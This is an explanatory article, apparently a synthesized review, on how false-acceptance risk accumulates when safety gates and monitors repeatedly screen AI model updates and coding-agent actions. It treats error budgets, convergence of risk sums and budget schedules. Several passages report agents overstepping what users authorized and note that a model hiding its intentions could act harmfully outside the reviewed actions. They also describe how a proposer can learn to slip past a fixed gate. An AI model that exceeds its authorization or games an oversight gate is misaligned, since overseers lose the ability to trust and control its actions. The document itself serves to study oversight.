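# Cumulative false-acceptance risk in repeated safety-gate decisions

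## What a repeated safety gate is and which error rates count

A safety gate is a rule that accepts or rejects candidates, which are proposed changes to an AI system or individual actions it is about to take. The gate may be a trained classifier, a statistical test, a set of evaluations with a pass mark, a program that checks proofs, or a person clicking "approve". Almost any gate will occasionally accept an unsafe candidate, an error called a false acceptance. A small chance of this error may be tolerable for one decision, but most gates make many decisions. The cumulative risk is the probability of at least one false acceptance over the whole deployment, and it never decreases as the number of decisions grows.

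Suppose a team submits 1,000 candidate updates a year to its gate, a fifth of them are unsafe, and the gate accepts 1% of the unsafe ones. The team should expect two of the roughly 200 unsafe updates to get through each year. The probability that any single update is both unsafe and accepted is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the probability of a year with no such event is 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. Although the gate stops 99% of unsafe updates, it will let at least one through in more than six years out of seven.

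The average of two errors a year holds whether or not the errors are correlated. The 13.5% figure assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. If the gate has a blind spot for one family of similar updates, its errors will tend to cluster, and the same average can then mean more years without errors and a few years with many.

### The rates and their names

The false-acceptance rate, δ_n, is the probability that the gate accepts at step n, given that the candidate is unsafe. In the example it is 0.01 at every step. The useful-acceptance rate is the same probability given that the candidate is safe. Papers call it the true positive rate, TPR_n. The unsafe share, π_n, is the probability that the candidate at step n is unsafe, here 0.2. The per-step risk, h_n, is the probability that step n brings a false acceptance. It equals π_n times δ_n, which is 0.002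 in the example. All four have the subscript n because they can change from step to step, since the team may retrain its gate and whatever produces the candidates may get better or worse.

So δ_n is a conditional rate and h_n is not, and the two are easy to confuse. Both can also be confused with a third rate, the share of accepted updates that are unsafe. If the example gate also passes half of the safe updates, it accepts about 402 updates in the year, two of them unsafe, which is 0.5%. The gate therefore wrongly accepts 1% of the unsafe candidates, its false acceptances make up 0.2% of all candidates and 0.5% of accepted updates, and all three error rates are correct.

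Sources also differ on what counts as a "positive". *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) treats a safe candidate as the positive case, so a true positive is a safe candidate that the gate accepts. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, a positive is a dangerous action. Its "false-negative rate" is therefore δ_n, and a "false positive" is a safe action that the classifier blocks. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user authorized, and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls (single actions such as running a command or fetching a web page).

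A δ_n of 17% means that the gate accepted 17% of the cases in a test set that contained only dangerous ones. Such cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so the share of all actions that go wrong can be far lower. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate at OpenAI, where a second AI agent reviews actions that would take the coding agent Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, so δ_n was about 0.097 on that test. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. If all seven denials were right, and if the reviewer catches real cases as often as synthetic ones, the 720 included nearly eight unsafe actions, of which a little under one was approved. That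 makes h_n about 0.00008 per action, more than a thousand times smaller than δ_n.

Both assumptions are big ones, and the estimate leaves out the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there undetected. Judging a claim about long-run risk first requires deciding whether "the gate" means the reviewer alone or the reviewer together with the rule that decides what it reviews.

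### What a sum of false-acceptance rates measures

The expected number of false acceptances over a deployment is the sum of the per-step risks, h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N, where N is the horizon, the number of decisions the gate will make. (The horizon is indefinite if no last decision is foreseen.) Papers often sum δ_n instead. Scrivens defines the error budget B, the total of per-step error rates that the operator allows, as Σδ_n, and uses the product of all (1 − δ_n) as the probability of never accepting an unsafe change. Neither expression includes π_n, so both are exact only if every candidate is unsafe.

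In the running example, Σδ_n is 10, five times the two false acceptances the team should expect. The product, 0.99^1000, is about 0.004%, which is even further off from the true 13.5% chance of a year with no false acceptances.

How much this matters depends on the share of proposals that are unsafe. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, ran three learned gates for 500 steps each on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Each step proposed a random change to the network's 240 parameters, and a change counted as unsafe if the robot then ran into an obstacle. The sums of δ_n for the three gates were 183.6, 13.5 and 45.2. About 19% of random changes to a safe controller leave it safe, so the unsafe share is about 0.81. At that share, the expected numbers of false acceptances would be roughly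 149, 11 and 37. This correction is modest and does not make any of the gates safe, but it would be very large for a coding agent whose actions are nearly all harmless.

Leaving π_n out is nonetheless defensible. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest reasoning in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a framework in which a self-improving system may adopt a change only after a statistical test. They define the error as the joint event that the candidate is bad and the system adopts it. Their test guarantees that a bad candidate passes attempt k with probability at most α_k, a level fixed before the test data come in, so the probability of the joint event is at most α_k times the probability that the candidate is bad. They replace that second factor with 1, its largest possible value, and add up the levels. The sum is an upper bound on the cumulative risk because the probability that at least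 one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

The operator can use this bound without knowing π_n, the share of candidates that are unsafe. The gate's designers can test the gate, but they may not know how many unsafe candidates next year's proposer will send, and a proposer that learns from rejections may send a quite different mix. However, not knowing the unsafe share means the gate must meet a stricter limit on δ_n. Suppose a team wants a cumulative risk of at most 5% over 1,000 decisions and divides that budget evenly. It must keep δ_n at or below 0.00005 if it knows nothing about the unsafe share, but 0.00025 is enough if it can show that the share never exceeds a fifth. A rule for dividing the budget among the steps is called a schedule.

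All these calculations depend on what counts as unsafe and what counts as a step. Scrivens counts a collision as unsafe, while Wu and colleagues count any adopted change that brings no improvement as an error, even if it does no harm. Wu and colleagues count every confirmation test they open as a step, including failed and interrupted ones, because each was a chance to err. A team that counted only its accepted updates would get a horizon that is too short.

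### Updates, releases and single actions

Developers put at least three kinds of candidate to a gate, and the horizons differ by orders of magnitude.

Model releases are the rarest gate decisions. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, with each model release, so the cards give a rough count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed on June 9, then cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and Claude Opus 5 on July 24. At that pace, which may not be typical, the company would make about twenty release decisions a year.

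Updates to a model already in service can be much more frequent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Before each deployment, the company runs the new version against its evaluation suites to look for significant regressions. This check is a gate, though aimed more at quality than at safety, and at full pace Cursor would make about 1,750 gate decisions a year. The running example falls in this range.

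Reviewing single actions requires far more decisions. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records at the University of Washington, the average session has 92.3 tool calls. The median is 23, and the top 1% of sessions have 1,262 or more. A team that runs 100 average sessions on each of 250 working days would make about 2.3 million tool calls a year. If 7.2% of them went to a reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer would make about 170,000 decisions a year.

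| Candidate | Decisions a year (rough) | Expected false acceptances at h_n = 0.002 | h_n that gives a 5% cumulative risk over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 0.04 | 1 in 390 |
| Model update | 1,750 | 3.5 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Reviewed agent action | 170,000 | 340 | 1 in 3.3 million |

A per-step risk that is acceptable for releases would be far too high for actions. However, the last column is not a suitable target for all three, because many bad actions are small and reversible, and an operator may reasonably accept some of them, whereas an unsafe model update stays in place and affects whatever comes after it.

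People who review permission prompts are also safety gates, and at this volume they are unreliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 143 testers blocked it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, so δ_n was about 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier. The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so δ_n can rise with n for a human gate. The study took place in a test environment and comes from the company that sells the classifier, so the comparison may well favor the classifier. Even so, 11% is far too high to keep the cumulative risk low over 170,000 decisions, unless dangerous actions were extremely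 rare.

### Where the question comes from

Statisticians first met this problem when testing many hypotheses. If each test has a small chance of a false positive, a researcher who runs enough of them will eventually report something untrue. The standard remedy is to set a total allowance for error and divide it among the tests. Online methods do this when hypotheses arrive one at a time with no known end. A problem close to the AI one later arose in medical regulation. After the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 to let makers of machine-learning software modify approved products, Feng and colleagues studied automatic approval rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulations, rules without an error guarantee regularly led to "bio-creep", a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals.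 A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studied approval when the data shift over time.

AI researchers came to the question through the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to get for learning systems. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies its own code, used test results instead of proofs to guide its search, and in October of that year Wu and colleagues proposed statistical certificates under a global error budget. Scrivens's two papers followed in March 2026. Scrivens presents the pairing of bounded risk with unbounded usefulness as new to both hypothesis testing and AI safety. The formal statement may be new, but the tension behind it is older. Wu and colleagues point out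 that Feng and colleagues had already bounded the probability of any bad approval over an infinite period, and had noticed that good changes became harder to approve as the budget ran down.

### Two demands that pull against each other

For a deployment with no fixed end, Scrivens writes the two demands as conditions on infinite sums. The false-acceptance rates must have a finite sum, Σδ_n < ∞, and the useful-acceptance rates must have an infinite sum, ΣTPR_n = ∞. The first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The second prevents the gate from meeting the first by rejecting every change.

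The running example fails the first demand. Its δ_n stays at 0.01, so the sum grows without limit, and after ten years the chance of a clean record is about two in a billion. One of the gates in Scrivens's robot experiment failed the other way. It rejected every candidate after step 42, which stopped its sum of δ_n at 13.5 and stopped all improvement along with it. (It had done its damage by then, since 13.5 over 42 steps is an average δ_n of about 0.32.)

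The same correction applies to the second sum. The expected number of useful acceptances is Σ(1 − π_n)TPR_n, so even a gate with a high TPR adds no useful acceptances once the proposer stops producing safe candidates.

The demands conflict because a gate that decides from measured features usually has one main control, its strictness, and making it stricter lowers both δ_n and TPR_n. Whether δ_n can fall fast enough while TPR_n falls slowly enough depends on how much safe and unsafe candidates look alike, and Scrivens proves that for a wide class of schedules both cannot happen together. The conflict is milder for a team with a fixed horizon. Over 1,000 decisions both sums are finite whatever the gate does, so the team has to ask whether the error total is small enough and how many useful updates the gate still accepts at that strictness.

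## Working out whether the total risk stays bounded

If a gate keeps making decisions indefinitely, its cumulative risk either levels off below 1 or climbs towards 1. Which one happens depends on the sum of the per-step risks, h_1 + h_2 + …, and on how errors at different steps are linked. A few standard results from probability theory settle most cases. Some of them require independent errors, so it matters which result a claim about long-run risk relies on.

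### The union bound

The previous section used the union bound, which limits the cumulative risk to the sum of the error levels. The bound holds because the number of false acceptances in a deployment is at least 1 whenever any occur, so its average is at least the probability that any occur. That average is Σh_n, so the cumulative risk is at most Σh_n.

This argument holds however the errors are linked. In the running example h_n is 0.002, so the risk over the first 100 updates is at most 20%. It is 18.1% if the errors are independent, and only 0.2% if they all occur together or not at all. The union bound is useful only while the sum is well below 1. Over the full year the sum is 2, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

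### Candidates that depend on earlier results

A proposer usually sees which of its candidates passed and chooses the next one accordingly. Wu and colleagues prove that error rates worked out for separate tests can still be added up if each test is valid given the history. This means that a bad candidate's chance of passing test k is at most α_k whatever has happened before the test opens, including the choice of the candidate.

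The proof starts by fixing one possible history, in which the candidate is either bad or not, though nobody knows which. A candidate that isn't bad cannot cause a false acceptance, and a bad one causes it with probability at most α_k. Averaged over all histories, the probability of a false acceptance at test k is therefore at most the average of α_k. If the levels never add up to more than the error budget in any history, the sum of their averages doesn't exceed it either. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false acceptance is then at most the error budget.

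The tests need not be independent of one another. The team may even choose α_k in light of earlier results, as long as it does so before it sees the data for test k. What would break the argument is a test that the proposer has already learned from. Suppose a gate scores every candidate on the same 500 cases and reports the scores. After enough rounds the proposer can fit its candidates to those cases, and a bad candidate may then pass far more often than α_k, even though a bad candidate from a newcomer would not. The levels still add up to the same total, but the total no longer bounds anything. (Wu and colleagues' protocol avoids this by drawing fresh test data once the candidate is frozen.)

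The same caution applies to any δ_n that a team measured on last year's candidates. That rate may not hold for this year's candidates, because this year's proposer has seen what the gate rejected.

### The probability of never making an error

If the steps are independent, the probability of no false acceptance in N steps is the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_N). As N grows without limit, and provided every h_n is below 1, this product approaches a positive limit if and only if Σh_n is finite.

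Suppose first that the sum diverges. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the product is at most e^(−Σh_n), which falls to zero as the sum grows.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then after some step m, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. By the union bound, the chance of any error after step m is below one half, so the product of the later factors is above one half. The first m factors are all positive, so their product is positive, and so is the full product.

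Without independence, the multiplication still works if each h_n is replaced by the probability of a false acceptance at step n given that none has happened yet. This probability is called the hazard in survival analysis. Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, use the same method to show that, under any kind of dependence, if every hazard is below 1, the chance of never seeing an event is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. However, a gate's hazard can differ greatly from its h_n, as in the case of an unknown error rate, discussed below.

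### What a finite sum guarantees

By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, if Σh_n is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many false acceptances occur, even if the errors are not independent. By the union bound, the chance of any false acceptance after step m is at most h_(m+1) + h_(m+2) + …, which shrinks to zero as m grows. Infinitely many errors would require an error after every m, so the probability of that is zero.

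If the false-acceptance rates δ_n have a finite sum, the errors eventually stop with probability 1, but no one can tell from the record whether the last one has already happened. Scrivens calls such a system "almost surely safe" over infinitely many steps because the product of all (1 − δ_n) is positive. This can mislead, because "almost surely" means with probability 1, while a positive product means only that the probability of never erring is above zero. That probability could be 99% or one in a million.

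This appears to be a wording error. The same paper's introduction and Scrivens's companion paper both correctly refer to a positive probability, and the theorems are unaffected because they concern only the sums. But a reader who took the phrase literally would mistake any finite error budget for a safety guarantee.

One of Scrivens's own gates shows that a gate can meet the condition of bounded risk and still be almost certain to accept an unsafe change. This gate rejected everything after step 42. If it kept doing so forever, its sum would stay at 13.5, which meets the condition. But if every candidate is unsafe, as in Scrivens's product, and the steps are independent, the chance that the gate never accepted an unsafe change is at most e^(−13.5), or about 1.4 in a million.

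### What an infinite sum implies

The second Borel–Cantelli lemma covers the opposite case, where Σh_n is infinite. If the errors are also independent, infinitely many false acceptances occur with probability 1. For every step m, the chance of no error from m onwards is at most exp(−Σ_{n≥m} h_n), which is zero because the remaining sum is still infinite.

Independence matters here. Suppose a gate has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it accept everything, and makes no errors without it. If every candidate is unsafe, h_n is 0.01 at every step and the sum is infinite, but there is a 99% chance that the gate never makes an error.

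The lemma doesn't need full independence. Biró and Curbelo collect weaker conditions, including a 1959 result by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showing that it is enough for every pair of events to be independent. It is also enough if no pair is positively correlated. The variance of the number of errors is then at most its mean, μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, therefore puts the chance of no errors at 1/μ or less. After ten years of the running example, μ is 20, so the chance of no errors is at most 5%, compared with about two in a billion under full independence.

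Neither condition is natural for safety gates, though, because a shared blind spot produces positive correlation, which these weaker conditions exclude.

### Lévy's version for steps that depend on the past

Paul Lévy's extension does not require independence. Let p_n be the probability of a false acceptance at step n given everything that has happened before it. Unlike h_n, p_n is random, because it depends on how the deployment has gone. Lévy showed that, with probability 1, the number of false acceptances is finite if Σp_n is finite and infinite if Σp_n is infinite.

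The gate with the hidden flaw is a good test case. Before the first decision, p_1 is 0.01. That decision shows whether the gate is flawed, and from then on p_n stays at 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. So Σp_n is infinite in the 1% of cases where the gate errs every time, and equals 0.01 in the 99% where it never errs.

A short proof of the divergent half also gives a usable number. It appears in *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026), a pure mathematics paper that adapts a 1973 result of Freedman's to events taken in reverse order. The same steps work in the ordinary order:

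1. Start with a score of 1. After each step, set the score to zero if a false acceptance has occurred, and otherwise divide it by (1 − p_n).
2. The score survives a step with probability 1 − p_n and then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p_n), so on average it does not change. Its expected value stays at 1.
3. If no false acceptance occurs while the values of p_n add up to t, the score has grown to at least e^t.
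4. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach e^t with probability at most e^(−t).

So the chance that the record stays clean while the conditional risks add up to t is at most e^(−t), however the steps are linked. In the running example, suppose p_n never falls below 0.002, whatever has happened before. Then the risks add up to at least 2 after 1,000 updates, and the chance of a clean year is at most e^(−2), or 13.5%. The calculation in the previous section gave the same figure but assumed independence. Linked errors can make a clean year more likely than that only if p_n drops below 0.002, for instance because a clean stretch is evidence that the gate is good.

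The errors will go on forever if p_n has a lower bound at each step and those bounds have an infinite sum. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) proves a version in which the lower bound may occasionally fail, as long as the probabilities of its failing have a finite sum. This fits a common worry about safety gates, that some unsafe candidates may look exactly like safe ones on everything the gate measures. If such candidates keep arriving at a steady rate and the gate keeps accepting the safe ones they resemble, p_n cannot fall towards zero and the false acceptances will never end.

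### Which schedules converge

We can now check whether the sum is finite for particular schedules. The easiest way to compare them is by how much risk a deployment adds each time its length doubles.

If the risk per step is constant, each doubling of the number of steps adds as much risk as all the steps before it. If the risk at step n is 1/n, each doubling adds about 0.69, so the total grows without bound. At 1/(n ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, the k-th doubling adds about 1/k. These additions shrink too slowly to keep the total finite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. At 1/(n ln² n), the k-th doubling adds roughly 1.44/k², and the total is finite. At 1/n^p, the total is finite exactly when p is greater than 1. With p = 2, each doubling adds about half as much as the one before.

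| Rate at step n | Sum over 1,000 steps | Sum over 1,000,000 steps | Sum over infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| 1/n | 7.49 | 14.39 | infinite |
| 1/(n ln n), from n = 2 | 2.73 | 3.42 | infinite |
| 1/(n ln² n), from n = 2 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| 1/n^1.1 | 5.57 | 8.07 | 10.58 |
| 1/n² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

A real schedule would multiply each rate by some small constant, which scales the sums but doesn't change which of them are finite.

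The table lists 1/n^1.1 next to 1/(n ln n). The sum of the first schedule converges and the sum of the second diverges, but over a million steps the convergent sum is more than twice as large. The divergent sum eventually overtakes it, after a number of steps that has more than 7,700 digits.

Nobody can tell from a finite record whether a gate's risks are summable, because changing finitely many terms doesn't affect whether a series converges. Scrivens fitted a curve of the form 1/n^p to the false-acceptance rates of the robot-control gates over 500 steps, and found p = 0.26 for a gate trained once and about 0.02 for one that kept adapting. Both exponents are far below 1, so the fitted rates sum to infinity. But Scrivens also classes the first gate's rate as constant, which suggests that 500 steps are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. A fit that gave p = 1.2, implying a bounded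 total, would have the same problem. A claim that the risks are summable has to rest on a rule that the operator enforces at every step, or on some reason why the rate must keep falling.

### When fewer candidates are unsafe

Σh_n is finite if either the unsafe share π_n or the false-acceptance rate δ_n falls fast enough. Suppose the gate never improves, so δ_n stays at 0.01, but the unsafe share falls as 0.2/n². Then Σδ_n is infinite, so the gate fails Scrivens's condition of bounded risk. But Σh_n is 0.002 × 1.64, or about 0.0033, so the cumulative risk over an unlimited deployment is at most about 0.33%. If the unsafe share fell only as 0.2/n, Σh_n would diverge, although it would reach only about 0.029 after a million steps.

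An operator may not be able to count on this, because the gate has no control over π_n, and a proposer under pressure to find bigger improvements may send more unsafe candidates over time. A proposer that learns from rejections also learns to avoid the unsafe candidates that the gate catches, but gets no signal about the ones that it misses. If the proposer in the running example stopped sending every unsafe candidate that the gate catches, the unsafe share would drop from 20% to around 0.2%, but δ_n would rise to 100%, and h_n would still be about 0.002 (slightly higher, because the missed candidates would be a larger share of what is left). A falling unsafe share therefore lowers h_n only if δ_n doesn't rise enough to offset it.

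### Convergence and size are separate questions

The total risk can be large even when Σh_n is finite. Suppose h_n = 0.5/n² and the steps are independent. The sum converges to about 0.82, and the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 64%. Most of that risk comes from the first step, which has a 50% chance of a false acceptance. Convergence does guarantee that the risk remaining after step n shrinks toward zero as n grows. In this example, the chance of any false acceptance after step 100 is at most 0.5%.

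The opposite case is h_n = 0.001/n. The sum is infinite, so if the steps are independent, the gate will make infinitely many errors. But the sum reaches 0.1 only after about 10^43 steps. At the 170,000 decisions a year estimated earlier for a reviewer of agent actions, that would take around 10^38 years. Over the first million steps, the cumulative risk is about 1.4%.

So for any deployment that could actually happen, the divergent schedule is much safer than the convergent one. Convergence still matters to an operator who promises a bound without naming a last step, because when the errors are independent, only a schedule with a finite sum supports that promise. That operator should also state the sum. An operator whose deployment has a known length can use the total over that length and ignore later steps. The next section covers how to choose between schedules.

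### When the error rate is constant but unknown

The calculations so far treat the risk at each step as known. In practice, a team may believe that its gate has a fixed per-step risk h but not know its value. The steps are then independent given h but not otherwise, since each error raises the team's estimate of h and each clean step lowers it. (*Remarks on Some Conditional Generalized Borel-Cantelli Lemmas* (2022) notes that, in general, conditional independence does not imply independence.) The chance of a clean record is then the average of (1 − h)^N over the possible values of h, weighted by how likely the team thinks each one is.

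This average can be much higher than the team would get by plugging in its best single estimate. Beta distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). All the beliefs in this table have a mean of 1%:

| Belief about the per-step risk | Chance of no error in 100 steps | Chance of no error in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 37% | about 2 in 10^44 |
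| Beta(1, 99) | 50% | 1% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 78% | 50% |
| 99% chance of 0, 1% chance of 1 | 99% | 99% |

The Beta(0.1, 9.9) belief gives a 52% chance that the true risk is below 1 in 10,000 and a 6% chance that it is above 5%. The 78% in the table comes mostly from the cases where the true risk is below 1 in 10,000.

The chance of a clean record falls slowly because the hazard, the probability of an error at the next step, shrinks as clean steps accumulate. Under this belief, the hazard after n clean steps is 0.1/(10 + n), so it drops from 1% at the start to 0.09% after 100 clean steps. It drops because a clean record makes it more likely that the gate was good all along, even though the gate itself has not improved. For large n the hazard behaves like 0.1/n, which has an infinite sum, so the chance of a clean record does eventually go to zero. That chance roughly halves with each thousandfold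 increase in the number of steps and is still about 31% after a million.

This comfort is justified when the spread of possible rates describes how rates actually vary among gates. A team might have records of many comparable gates, most nearly perfect and a few poor, in about the proportions that Beta(0.1, 9.9) implies. If the new gate comes from the same population and its rate stays constant, it has about a 78% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error.

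The higher forecast from a wide distribution is not justified when the team chose that distribution because it had no data. The function (1 − h)^N is convex in h (its graph curves upwards), so widening the distribution around the same mean can only raise the average chance of N clean steps. The team could therefore get a more favourable forecast by knowing less about its gate. If the team knows only that the mean is 1%, the chance of 100 clean steps could be anything from 37% to 99%, and a cautious team would claim only 37%.

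Not knowing the rate also doesn't reduce the expected number of errors, which is one per 100 steps in every row of the table. Under the Beta(0.1, 9.9) belief, 78% of deployments have no errors in their first 100 steps, and the other 22% average 4.6 each. An operator worried about a single catastrophic error may reasonably care about the 78%. But if harm grows with each unsafe candidate accepted, the operator should expect as much harm as from a gate whose risk is known to be 1%.

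## Choosing what to bound and how to spread the error budget

An operator with an error budget has to decide what the budget limits and how much of it each step may use. The choice of what to limit depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a false acceptance.

### What to bound

Statisticians have developed several ways to limit errors over a long series of tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, here "this candidate is bad", and rejecting that hypothesis means accepting the candidate. Let R be the number of acceptances and V the number of false ones. The table lists four quantities that an operator might keep at or below 0.05, and what each limit allows over 10,000 decisions if the gate accepts 4,000 candidates.

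| Quantity held to 0.05 | Usual name | What the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that V is at least 1 | Familywise error rate | A 5% chance of false acceptances, in any number |
| Average of V | Per-family error rate | 0.05 false acceptances on average |
| Average of V/R (0 if R is 0) | False discovery rate | About 200 false acceptances |
| Average of V over the latest 1,000 decisions | Windowed count | 0.5 false acceptances on average |

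The familywise error rate is what earlier sections called cumulative risk. It suits irreversible harm, where a single false acceptance is already a disaster. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) describes it as the usual requirement for confirmatory clinical trials. Its weakness is that it treats one error the same as a thousand. For example, the previous section's gate with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw has a familywise error rate of only 1%, but it makes an average of ten errors over 1,000 unsafe candidates.

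A limit on the expected number of errors is stricter, since by the union bound it also limits the familywise error rate. It suits cases where each error adds harm, and the simple schedules below already provide it. Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, point out that fixed test levels adding up to B keep the expected number of errors at or below B.

The definition of an error matters as much as the criterion. Wu and colleagues simulated a stream of changes that helped, did nothing or did harm. With a lifetime budget, 0.15–0.20% of runs contained at least one error, compared with 3.35–3.95% when each candidate faced a separate 5% test. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting changes with no effect. Even the separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. Before adopting a stricter criterion,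 an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm should define an error as accepting a harmful change.

The false discovery rate suits cases where harm can be undone and the operator cares about the general quality of what the gate accepts. It does not limit the number of false acceptances. In the running example, 0.5% of accepted updates are unsafe, a tenth of what a 5% limit allows, yet the team still gets two unsafe updates a year for as long as it runs the gate. A gate that makes one false acceptance after every 19 correct ones never exceeds a 5% share, but its number of false acceptances grows without limit.

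Bounding the share of acceptances that are bad also lets a gate with a good record make many errors in a row. After 1,000 correct acceptances, it could accept 52 bad candidates in a row and the share would still be below 5%. Statisticians call this piggybacking, and a proposer could exploit it by sending many trivial but safe changes. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a manufacturer could inflate its number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equivalent models. They therefore divide the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of models that have proved better than the previous benchmark, a count that is harder to inflate.

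The false discovery rate is also only an average. A rate of 5% allows a 5% chance that everything the gate accepts is unsafe. Xu and Ramdas (2021), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, instead bound the probability that the unsafe share of acceptances ever exceeds a chosen limit once the gate has made a certain number of acceptances. Bounding the false discovery rate can still be strict. If every candidate is unsafe, a single acceptance makes that share 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

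Another option is to count only recent errors. Feng and colleagues bound the expected number of bad approvals over the latest W steps. They consider an infinite W too strict in most cases, but W = 1 can lead to bad results in the long run. Their simulations used a limit of 0.2 over 15 steps, which would allow about 13 bad approvals over 1,000 steps. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes a smoother version, which discounts old decisions when calculating the share of approvals that are bad. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a decision loses half its weight after 69 steps.

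A window or a discount makes sense if the operator will find and reverse a bad update before it drops out of the count. Neither bounds the lifetime risk, because a gate with a small constant error rate can meet the limit forever. Renewing a budget every year doesn't bound it either (discussed in a later section).

### Schedules for a fixed or unknown horizon

A schedule sets the test level α_k for each step k. The table compares five schedules whose levels add up to B = 0.05. The first two need a fixed horizon, here N = 1,000.

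| Schedule | Horizon | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/N | Fixed | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| B/(kH_N) | Fixed | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
| B/[k(k+1)] | Indefinite | 1 in 40 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 202,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 6B/(π²k²) | Indefinite | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33 million |
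| B/(Zk ln²(k+1)) | Indefinite | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |

In the second row, the finite harmonic schedule, H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about 7.49 for 1,000 steps. In the last row, Z is a constant, about 3.39, that makes the infinite total equal B. Wu and colleagues recommend the uniform schedule as a transparent reference when the horizon is fixed, and a summable schedule when it is not. Uniform spending is best when all steps are identical, as the next section explains.

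The schedule B/[k(k+1)] is convenient because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel, leaving exactly B/(n+1) after n steps. It uses half the budget on the first test and 91% on the first ten. The logarithmic schedule starts even more steeply, but its levels are higher from step 53 onwards, and after 1,000 steps it still has about 4% of the budget left, compared with 0.1% for B/[k(k+1)]. Scrivens's main impossibility theorem does not cover the logarithmic schedule, because it applies only to schedules of the form c/n^p with p above 1.

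An operator can have an indefinite schedule without using so much of the budget at the start. The levels Bm/[(k+m−1)(k+m)] also add up to B, for any positive whole number m, and the first m steps use half the budget. With m = 1,000, the level is about 1 in 20,000 at step 1, the same as under the uniform schedule, and about 1 in 80,000 at step 1,000. This suits a team that expects to make around a thousand decisions but can't promise to stop there.

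A fixed schedule offers no such protection. If a team keeps using the uniform level after step 1,000, its error total reaches 0.10 at step 2,000 and 0.50 at step 10,000. The harmonic schedule overruns more slowly, reaching 0.055 and 0.065 at the same steps, but its sum also diverges. Once a team has used the whole budget, it has to stop accepting candidates or announce a larger bound.

A team that learns of the extension earlier can do better by spreading its unused budget over the remaining steps. Suppose it has used 0.02 of the budget after 400 steps and now expects 2,000 steps in all. It can divide the remaining 0.03 equally among the next 1,600 steps, at 0.00001875 each. This is valid because the team sets the new levels before it opens the tests. However, it can't go back to step 1 of the schedule. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the budget without a separate argument breaks the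 original lifetime guarantee.

### When some steps are worth more than others

A fix for a serious security hole may deserve more of the budget than a minor gain in speed. Let T_k(δ) be the useful-acceptance rate the gate can reach at step k with a false-acceptance rate of at most δ. Let v_k be the value of accepting a safe candidate at that step, multiplied by the chance that the candidate is safe. The operator wants to maximize the sum of v_k T_k(δ_k) while the δ_k add up to at most B.

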